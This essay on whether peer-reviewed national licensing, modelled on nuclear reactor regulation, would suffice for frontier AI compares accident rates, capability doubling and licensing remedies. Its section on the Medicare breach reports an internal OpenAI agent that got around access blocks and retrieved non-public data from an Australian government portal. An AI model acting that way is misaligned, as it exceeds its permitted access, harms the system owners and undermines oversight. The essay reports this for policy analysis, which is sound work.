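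Companies have made voluntary promises instead. The White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The same month, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to match this, as the news agency ANI reported. Embedded evaluators could be useful, as resident inspectors were at Olkiluoto 3, because people on site notice things that never reach a written report. But the evaluators are there with the company's permission, while the inspectors worked for a regulator that could stop construction.

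Many governments have also set up AI safety institutes. According to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, these bodies test advanced models, do safety research and exchange information, but have no direct regulatory power. They are closer to the technical organisations that advise a nuclear regulator than to the regulator itself. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes turning them into independent national regulators with authority over models above certain thresholds. That would supply the missing regulator, but companies that agree to let an institute test their models might be less forthcoming once it could refuse a release.

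### Standards, reports and peer review

Agreed standards are only partly in place. The EU has a code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, and several companies have written frameworks that set out tests and precautions for increasingly capable models. In Seoul in 2024, governments said they would try to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe, and aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit. That summit, in Paris in February 2025, adopted none. Governments therefore have no international requirement to cite when they think another country's rules are too weak.

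Safety culture might be easier to start with, because reviewers can examine it without an agreed limit on what a model may do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that the concept came from the nuclear industry and that the IAEA assesses it by visiting facilities and reviewing documents and procedures. The paper also reviews work by researchers who want audits of AI developers' safety culture to become common practice.

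No treaty requires states to report to one another on how they regulate frontier AI. The UN has created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but the panel assesses the science and does not question governments about their own inspectors. The OECD collects reports under a scheme it launched in 2025, but these are voluntary and come from companies.

AI incident notification has advanced further within countries than between them. The EU and California require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. After Chernobyl, governments accepted a treaty duty to warn other states of nuclear accidents. No treaty yet imposes a similar duty for AI, so a government that learns of a dangerous model from its own developers has no general obligation to tell anyone abroad.

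The joint work of the AI institutes is the closest thing in AI to nuclear peer review. Belfield describes an agreement under which the British and American institutes planned to run at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model and explore staff exchanges. An international network of institutes has also tested models together. This work resembles the shared review of the EPR reactor more than an IRRS mission, because the institutes compare their methods and results but do not examine whether another country's laws are adequate or whether its officials can resist pressure from a company.

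AI regulators have no system of peer review, and most of what one would require is also missing. Foreign officials could visit the European Commission's AI Office now and ask whether it has enough people to test the models it oversees. They could say if they thought it had too few, but they would have no agreed standard to judge it against.

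## Whether peer-reviewed national licensing would be enough for frontier AI

Visits by foreign officials to AI regulators could grow into a system of peer-reviewed national licensing. Each state would license its own developers, and reviewers from other states could criticise its decisions but not overrule them. Whether that would be enough depends largely on how bad the worst AI failure could be.

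### The case that it would be enough

The main advantage of such a system is that governments might agree to it. They have refused international control of reactors since 1946, and in 2011 they refused to make reviews compulsory worldwide. Yet every state that runs a power reactor, except Iran, has joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Non-binding reviews leave a government's sovereignty intact, so the United States and China could both take part without either giving the other a veto. There is some sign that they might. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

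Reviews could also begin before anyone has agreed how dangerous a model is allowed to be. Even without a capability threshold, a visiting team could notice that a regulator has nobody who can run a test, or that companies decide for themselves which incidents to report. Belfield thinks international governance of frontier AI could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, so a handful of regulators would be responsible for almost all frontier models. Reviewers could then spend months on each country, whereas an IRRS team has at most four and a half days for interviews and observation.

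Peer review would also build scarce skills. When Australia announced plans for an AI safety regulator in November 2026, Prins Ralson, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked about the experts it would need: "Where are those people in the plan?" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). A new regulator could learn from visiting reviewers and send its own staff on missions abroad. Good ideas would spread the same way. If one country found a reliable way to make developers report incidents, others would hear about it from people who had seen it working.

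A defender could add that the national licence is the main safeguard, and that peer review only has to keep the regulators competent and honest. The defender could also fairly challenge anyone who thinks this insufficient to name something better that states would accept. But that challenge shows only that peer review may be the best arrangement available, and it could still be too weak.

Peer-reviewed national licensing would be enough if the world could survive the failures regulators learn from, and if the technology changed slowly enough for reviewers to keep up. Regulators would also need standards to apply and the power to refuse a licence, and states would have to gain little from lax regulation. Nuclear power roughly meets these conditions, with exceptions such as Iran and occupied Zaporizhzhia.

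### What the nuclear accident rate would mean for AI

Reactor regulation became stricter mainly after accidents, so any assessment of it should include the harm from those accidents. World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, an industry publication, counts three significant accidents at power plants (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in more than 20,000 reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year, so the rate is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years. The rate is higher if one counts damaged reactors instead of accidents, because three reactors melted down at Fukushima.

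Engineers had calculated lower rates. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* gives estimates from the early 2000s of one core damage accident per 20,000 to 50,000 reactor-years. The table applies each rate to the 417 reactors that the IAEA counted in operation on 17 July 2026.

| Basis | Rate | Expected interval for 417 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Three accidents | One per 6,700 reactor-years | 16 years |
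| Five damaged reactors | One per 4,000 reactor-years | 10 years |
| Estimates from the early 2000s | One per 20,000 to 50,000 reactor-years | 48 to 120 years |

The observed rates are rough because they rest on only three accidents. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 2,300 to one in 32,000 reactor-years. Visualizing Energy also warns that the result depends heavily on the period chosen. A count from just after Chernobyl to 10 March 2011, the day before the Fukushima accident, would show no accidents in almost 25 years. Today's plants are probably safer than the historical average, since the frequency of core damage at American reactors fell by a factor of five between 1992 and 2005.

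If the rate of one accident per 6,700 reactor-years is taken at face value, today's reactors together have about a 46% chance of at least one more accident in the next ten years. Countries with nuclear power have in effect accepted a risk of roughly this size. They could do so because each accident, even Chernobyl, however terrible for the people nearby, left other countries able to investigate it and change their rules.

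The same rate would be unacceptable for a technology in which one failure could do irreversible damage worldwide. Suppose that 50 frontier models are in service at any time, and that governments want to keep the chance of a global catastrophe below 1% over a century. Catastrophic failures could then occur no more than about once per 500,000 model-years, which is about 75 times stricter than one accident per 6,700 reactor-years. Nobody could confirm such a low rate from experience, so regulators would have to rely on calculation. The nuclear estimates are not an encouraging precedent, although three accidents are too few to prove that they were wrong.

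The comparison has a weakness, because it is uncertain whether a frontier model could cause a global catastrophe. Governments that disagree about this will also disagree about peer review. Planning to learn from accidents is reasonable if a government expects the worst AI accident to resemble Fukushima, but not if it thinks the damage could be global, because the lesson might come too late.

### Nine doublings between two meetings

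AI models also change much faster than reactors. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts its recent doubling time at roughly four months, and the UK AI Security Institute published a similar figure in May 2026.

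At that pace, the horizon would double nine times in the three years between two review meetings under the Convention, a 512-fold increase. Developers whose models could handle one-hour tasks at the first meeting would have models that could handle 512-hour tasks, or about three months of full-time work, at the second.

The factor of 512 is an illustration, not a forecast. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so most of the range in this example lies beyond what it can measure. The doubling time is also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Over three years, the faster rate would give a factor of about 5,000 and the slower one about 35. The tasks mostly involve software, and a model that can complete tasks 512 times as long isn't 512 times as dangerous. Still, even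 a factor of 35 is far more change than a reactor undergoes between two review meetings.

Defenders of peer review can reply that the reviewers would examine regulators, not models. Laws that let officials demand information and rules that protect the head of the regulator from dismissal do not go out of date every four months. This reply is good for laws and institutions but weaker for technical skill, because a regulator's tests could be excellent at one meeting and useless by the next. Praise for those tests in a report would then give false reassurance for up to three years.

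More frequent reviews would help. A yearly cycle would leave three doublings between reviews, a factor of eight, and a serious incident could lead to an extra review within weeks. The Convention's parties could hardly manage this because they have 79 presentations to hear, but a group focused on the few countries with frontier developers could. Building the institutions is harder, and Belfield thinks it may take "years or decades".

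### Standards to apply and the power to refuse

Today's AI rules are better at identifying which models need scrutiny than at establishing which ones a regulator should reject. Belfield explains that governments use the computation used in training as a proxy for risk, because people often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained or even released. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations, for example, is easy to check and affects only a few companies. But it works like a rule that requires a licence for any reactor above a certain size without giving the regulator criteria for granting or refusing one.

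Protection against theft is closer to having a usable standard. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for AI models. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met the third level, which should probably stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Reviewers could cite these levels much as an IRRS team cites the IAEA's requirements, and ask which level a regulator demands and how it checks compliance. They could start now, while researchers are still working out how to measure the more dangerous abilities.

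The power to refuse a licence is still largely missing, and so are some of the means to use it. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, describes different gaps in the United States and China. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, but the main US testing centre has a budget of only $15 million a year. The British institute has nearly $90 million, although British developers released only one such model. The Chinese government has wide powers over companies but divides oversight among several agencies. Many of the best technical experts work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to the most advanced models.

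A peer review team would be good at finding faults of this sort, and its report might help an agency get more money or staff. But it would be reviewing preparations for a licensing system that did not exist yet. The IRRS missions to Japan could recommend changes in how the regulator inspected plants because Japan already had a regulator and a licensing law. An AI team would first have to recommend that most governments create both, and those governments could ignore the recommendation indefinitely.

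### An American agent in an Australian health portal

In June 2026 an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, caused a cross-border incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. OpenAI was using its agent internally to research medical spending, without the safeguards its public models usually have. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public data.

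The direct harm was small. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the portal held only aggregated data on healthcare use, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The company said its models "took actions we did not intend". Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had found a way around the blocks it met. He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

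Slow notification was the bigger failure. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after the company searched billions of past runs, but OpenAI took at least another 29 days to tell Australia. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff first looked at the message almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email and three months after the breach itself. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, and Australia was responsible for the last nine days.

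Peer-reviewed licensing of public releases would probably not have prevented this, because the agent was internal. Finland's nuclear regulator controls what happens at a reactor well before the plant sells any electricity. An AI licence would similarly have to cover a company's internal use and testing, at least when a model can reach the internet. Even then, Australia would have had no say in the American licence, although the agent acted on an Australian computer.

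A notification treaty like the one that followed Chernobyl might not have helped either, because a government can only report what it knows. According to Delo, no US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and the White House accord of September 2026 sets no deadline for telling regulators. According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was still voluntary.

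The same gap could weaken the warning channel that the United States and China are setting up. Bessent said it would let either side promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. If companies are free to wait a month before telling anyone, as OpenAI did, governments will often learn of incidents too late to warn each other promptly.

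Peer reviewers could have spotted this weakness in advance by asking whether American companies must report incidents, to whom and how quickly. It is less certain that a recommendation would have changed anything, because bills on the subject have stalled in Congress. In Australia, the incident itself brought results faster than most reviews do. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review by its own agencies. One calls on it to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

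Australia also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models. Another proposal would make it a crime for a developer not to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its model. Legislation is due in 2027. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, argued that governments should first consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion. He has a point, because a new offence will achieve little if existing laws are not enforced.

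The Medicare breach therefore supports arguments on both sides. Australia suffered a minor loss and responded with better rules, which is how regulators are supposed to learn. But it learned of the breach only because OpenAI searched its records and decided to report what it found. With a more damaging agent, there might not be three months to find and report a breach.

### What a lax state could gain

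A country with lax reactor licensing bears much of the risk itself, because its own people live closest to the plant. A reactor's electricity cannot travel far, but an AI company can serve customers around the world from one country. A government that approves a risky model may therefore collect much of the profit while bearing only a small part of the risk.

Having more regulators then makes it more likely that a dangerous model will be approved somewhere. Suppose ten countries each have a 90% chance of refusing the model, their decisions are independent, and a developer needs only one approval. The chance that at least one country approves it is 65%. If peer review raised each regulator's chance of refusing to 95%, the figure would still be 40%. Other countries could keep the model off their own markets, which would protect their consumers but would not stop an agent abroad from reaching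 their computers over the internet, as the OpenAI agent did.

Companies cannot move quite as freely as this example assumes, because the largest data centres need advanced chips and enormous amounts of power. For now, competition between the United States and China probably matters more than small states offering easy licences. Each government may hesitate to refuse a model if it expects the other to approve a similar one. Stafford and colleagues, cited by Hatz, modelled technology races and found that closely matched competitors were particularly dangerous. They also found that spending on safety can increase risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

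Peer review does little about this incentive. A critical report might embarrass a lax government, but a lead in AI is worth far more to it than a good report. Belfield's proposal to sell advanced chips only to countries with certified regulators would give states a stronger reason to regulate, at least if they have to import those chips. It would have less effect on the United States, which designs most of the chips, and it might push China to develop its own more quickly.

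### Fifty licences and one fatal flaw

A simple calculation shows how effective peer review would have to be if one bad decision could cause a global catastrophe. Regulators grant *k* licences, and each decision has a probability *p* of missing a fatal flaw. Peer review prevents a share *c* of these misses, which leaves a probability of *p*(1 − *c*) for each licence. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all of them turn out safe is 1 − *p*(1 − *c*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The probability *P* of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

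P = 1 − (1 − p(1 − c))^k

The table uses invented values of 50 licences and a 1% chance of a fatal miss for each.

| Share of misses prevented by peer review | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 39% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 5% |
| 98% | 1% |

Preventing half of the misses would be a remarkable achievement for a review system. It would nearly halve the risk of catastrophe, to 22%, but few people would accept that. If the number of licences then doubled to 100, the risk would return to 39%. To bring it down to 1% for 50 licences, peer review would have to prevent 98% of the misses, and nothing in the nuclear record suggests that it can. The IRRS team that visited Japan in 2007 found several real weaknesses, but the country remained about as exposed to a tsunami as before.

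The result depends heavily on *p*, which nobody knows. If the chance of a fatal miss were 0.01% instead of 1%, the total risk for 50 licences would be about 0.5% even without peer review. People who think advanced AI is fairly safe can therefore accept the formula and reject the conclusion. The formula is still useful because it shows that they are relying on either a very low chance of a fatal miss or a small number of licences, neither of which peer review provides.

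The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Regulators are likely to use the same tests, read the same research and trust the same experts. Several may license the same model, or models that different companies trained by similar methods. If the tests can't detect some kind of flaw, every regulator that relies on them will miss it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that all regulators share such a blind spot. If they do, each of the 50 decisions has a 10% chance of missing a fatal flaw. If they don't, no decision misses one. The average chance per licence is still 1%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 39% to about 10%, because the failures all occur in the scenario where regulators share the blind spot. In that scenario, they would approve about five fatally flawed models.

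Peer review now helps much less, even though the total risk is lower. If it prevented half of the misses, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from about 10% to about 9%, because with 50 licences at least one flawed model would almost certainly still get through. Even preventing half is optimistic, since reviewers who use the same tests have the same blind spot. Japan's double check had the same weakness, and a third team using the same guides would have changed little. A team with a different method, such as a stress test, would have had a better chance of finding the problem.

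### Four ways to strengthen the reviews

If governments decided that peer review alone was too weak, they could make it mandatory and publish the results, let reviewers re-examine individual licences, give an international body the power to suspend a model, or require an international licence. The table compares these options.

| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would leave | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
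| Mandatory, published reviews | Governments avoiding review or hiding its results | Governments ignoring the criticism | Less candour; some states might stay out |
| Review of individual licences | Errors and false data in particular decisions | Blind spots that reviewers share | Access to secrets; demand for scarce experts |
| Power to suspend | Dangers that appear between reviews | Copies already stolen or published | False alarms; possible use against rivals |
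| International licence | One lax state approving a model alone | Secret development; errors by the licensing body | Loss of sovereignty; delay; concentrated power |

Mandatory reviews are the least ambitious change, and the European Union already requires them for nuclear regulators. A host could no longer decline a review or leave out its weakest agency. Besides the usual worry about candour, security is a stronger reason to keep reports secret in AI than in most nuclear reviews, because a report might describe a weakness that criminals could use. Australia published the recommendations of its review of the Medicare breach but not the full report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Reviewers could do the same, but readers would have to trust that the recommendations matched the findings.

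Peer review could go deeper by examining individual licences. A foreign team could choose a few licensing decisions, read the evidence and repeat some of the tests, which might catch the kind of manipulation that Japan's regulator missed at Hamaoka. This is also the most direct way to raise the share of errors that peer review prevents, provided the team brings its own tests.

Lack of trust between countries would make peer review of frontier AI difficult. Hatz describes Ding's research on American cooperation over nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies takes close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. It is hard to imagine OpenAI opening its most advanced model to Chinese officials, or a Chinese developer opening its own to American officials.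 Reviewers from third countries might be acceptable to both sides if they worked on the developer's premises and took nothing away. But there may be too few such reviewers, since most people with the right skills work for AI companies.

A power to suspend would let an international body act between reviews. It could order a developer to stop using a model for, say, 30 days while experts investigated. The power would be of little use without a duty to report incidents, because the body would need prompt information.

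Rivals could abuse the power to suspend a release by raising a false alarm just before a competitor's launch. To reduce this danger, the body could be required to give its reasons, win the votes of states on both sides of a rivalry, and let the order lapse unless it found new evidence. But each of these safeguards would make the power slower to use and easier to block. If the United States and China could each veto a suspension, suspensions would mainly affect companies from other countries, which don't build the most capable models.

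An international licence would go furthest, because no state could approve a frontier model alone and a developer would gain nothing by finding a lenient regulator. In the example of ten regulators, the chance that a dangerous model is approved would fall from 65% to 10% if a single international body, as careful as each of the ten, made the decision instead.

The failure of the Baruch Plan is the usual reason to think that states would refuse an international licensing agency. Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that a plan for AI will not look fair to rivals if it locks in one country's lead. A licensing agency set up while American companies were ahead could easily look to China like an attempt to do so. Boudreaux contrasts the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible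 only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. No such shared interest has been established for AI.

Other critics worry more about the harm central licensing could do if it succeeded. The agency would decide which companies could build a very valuable technology, so governments and companies would try hard to influence it. Established developers could use expensive requirements to keep out newcomers. A small group of states might also decide how much access countries without AI companies had to the technology, a complaint that some already make about nuclear governance. The agency would hold secrets worth stealing, and if it did its work badly, no other authority could correct it.

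A less familiar but serious objection to having a single agency set the tests worldwide is that any risk its tests missed would be missed in every country. Ten national regulators may be easier for a developer to get around, but they can at least disagree with one another.

Supporters of central licensing could reply that a model could be required to have approval from both the international agency and its home regulator. National regulators could then still refuse a dangerous model that the agency had approved by mistake. The agency could also use two teams with different methods, and its authority could be limited to the few most capable models. These measures would address much of the worry about errors and some of the worry about power, but they would not satisfy a government that refuses to let foreigners stop its own companies.

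Supporters can answer the argument from the Baruch Plan by pointing out that political limits sometimes move quickly. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who found that between 1944 and 1951 leading governments seriously discussed proposals that would normally have seemed naive. A major AI accident might have a similar effect, but governments settled for weak rules after both Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the first major AI accident were global, governments might not get another chance to negotiate.

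Time is also a problem for every remedy that needs a treaty. If an international licence took ten years to set up and the four-month doubling continued, task length would double 30 times before the first licence was issued. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but the agency would probably still face models very unlike those its founders had in mind. Governments that believe one failure could be global would therefore have to consider slowing development while they built the agency. Slowing development would cost them and their companies far more than the licensing itself, and rivals would have to agree to it at the same time.
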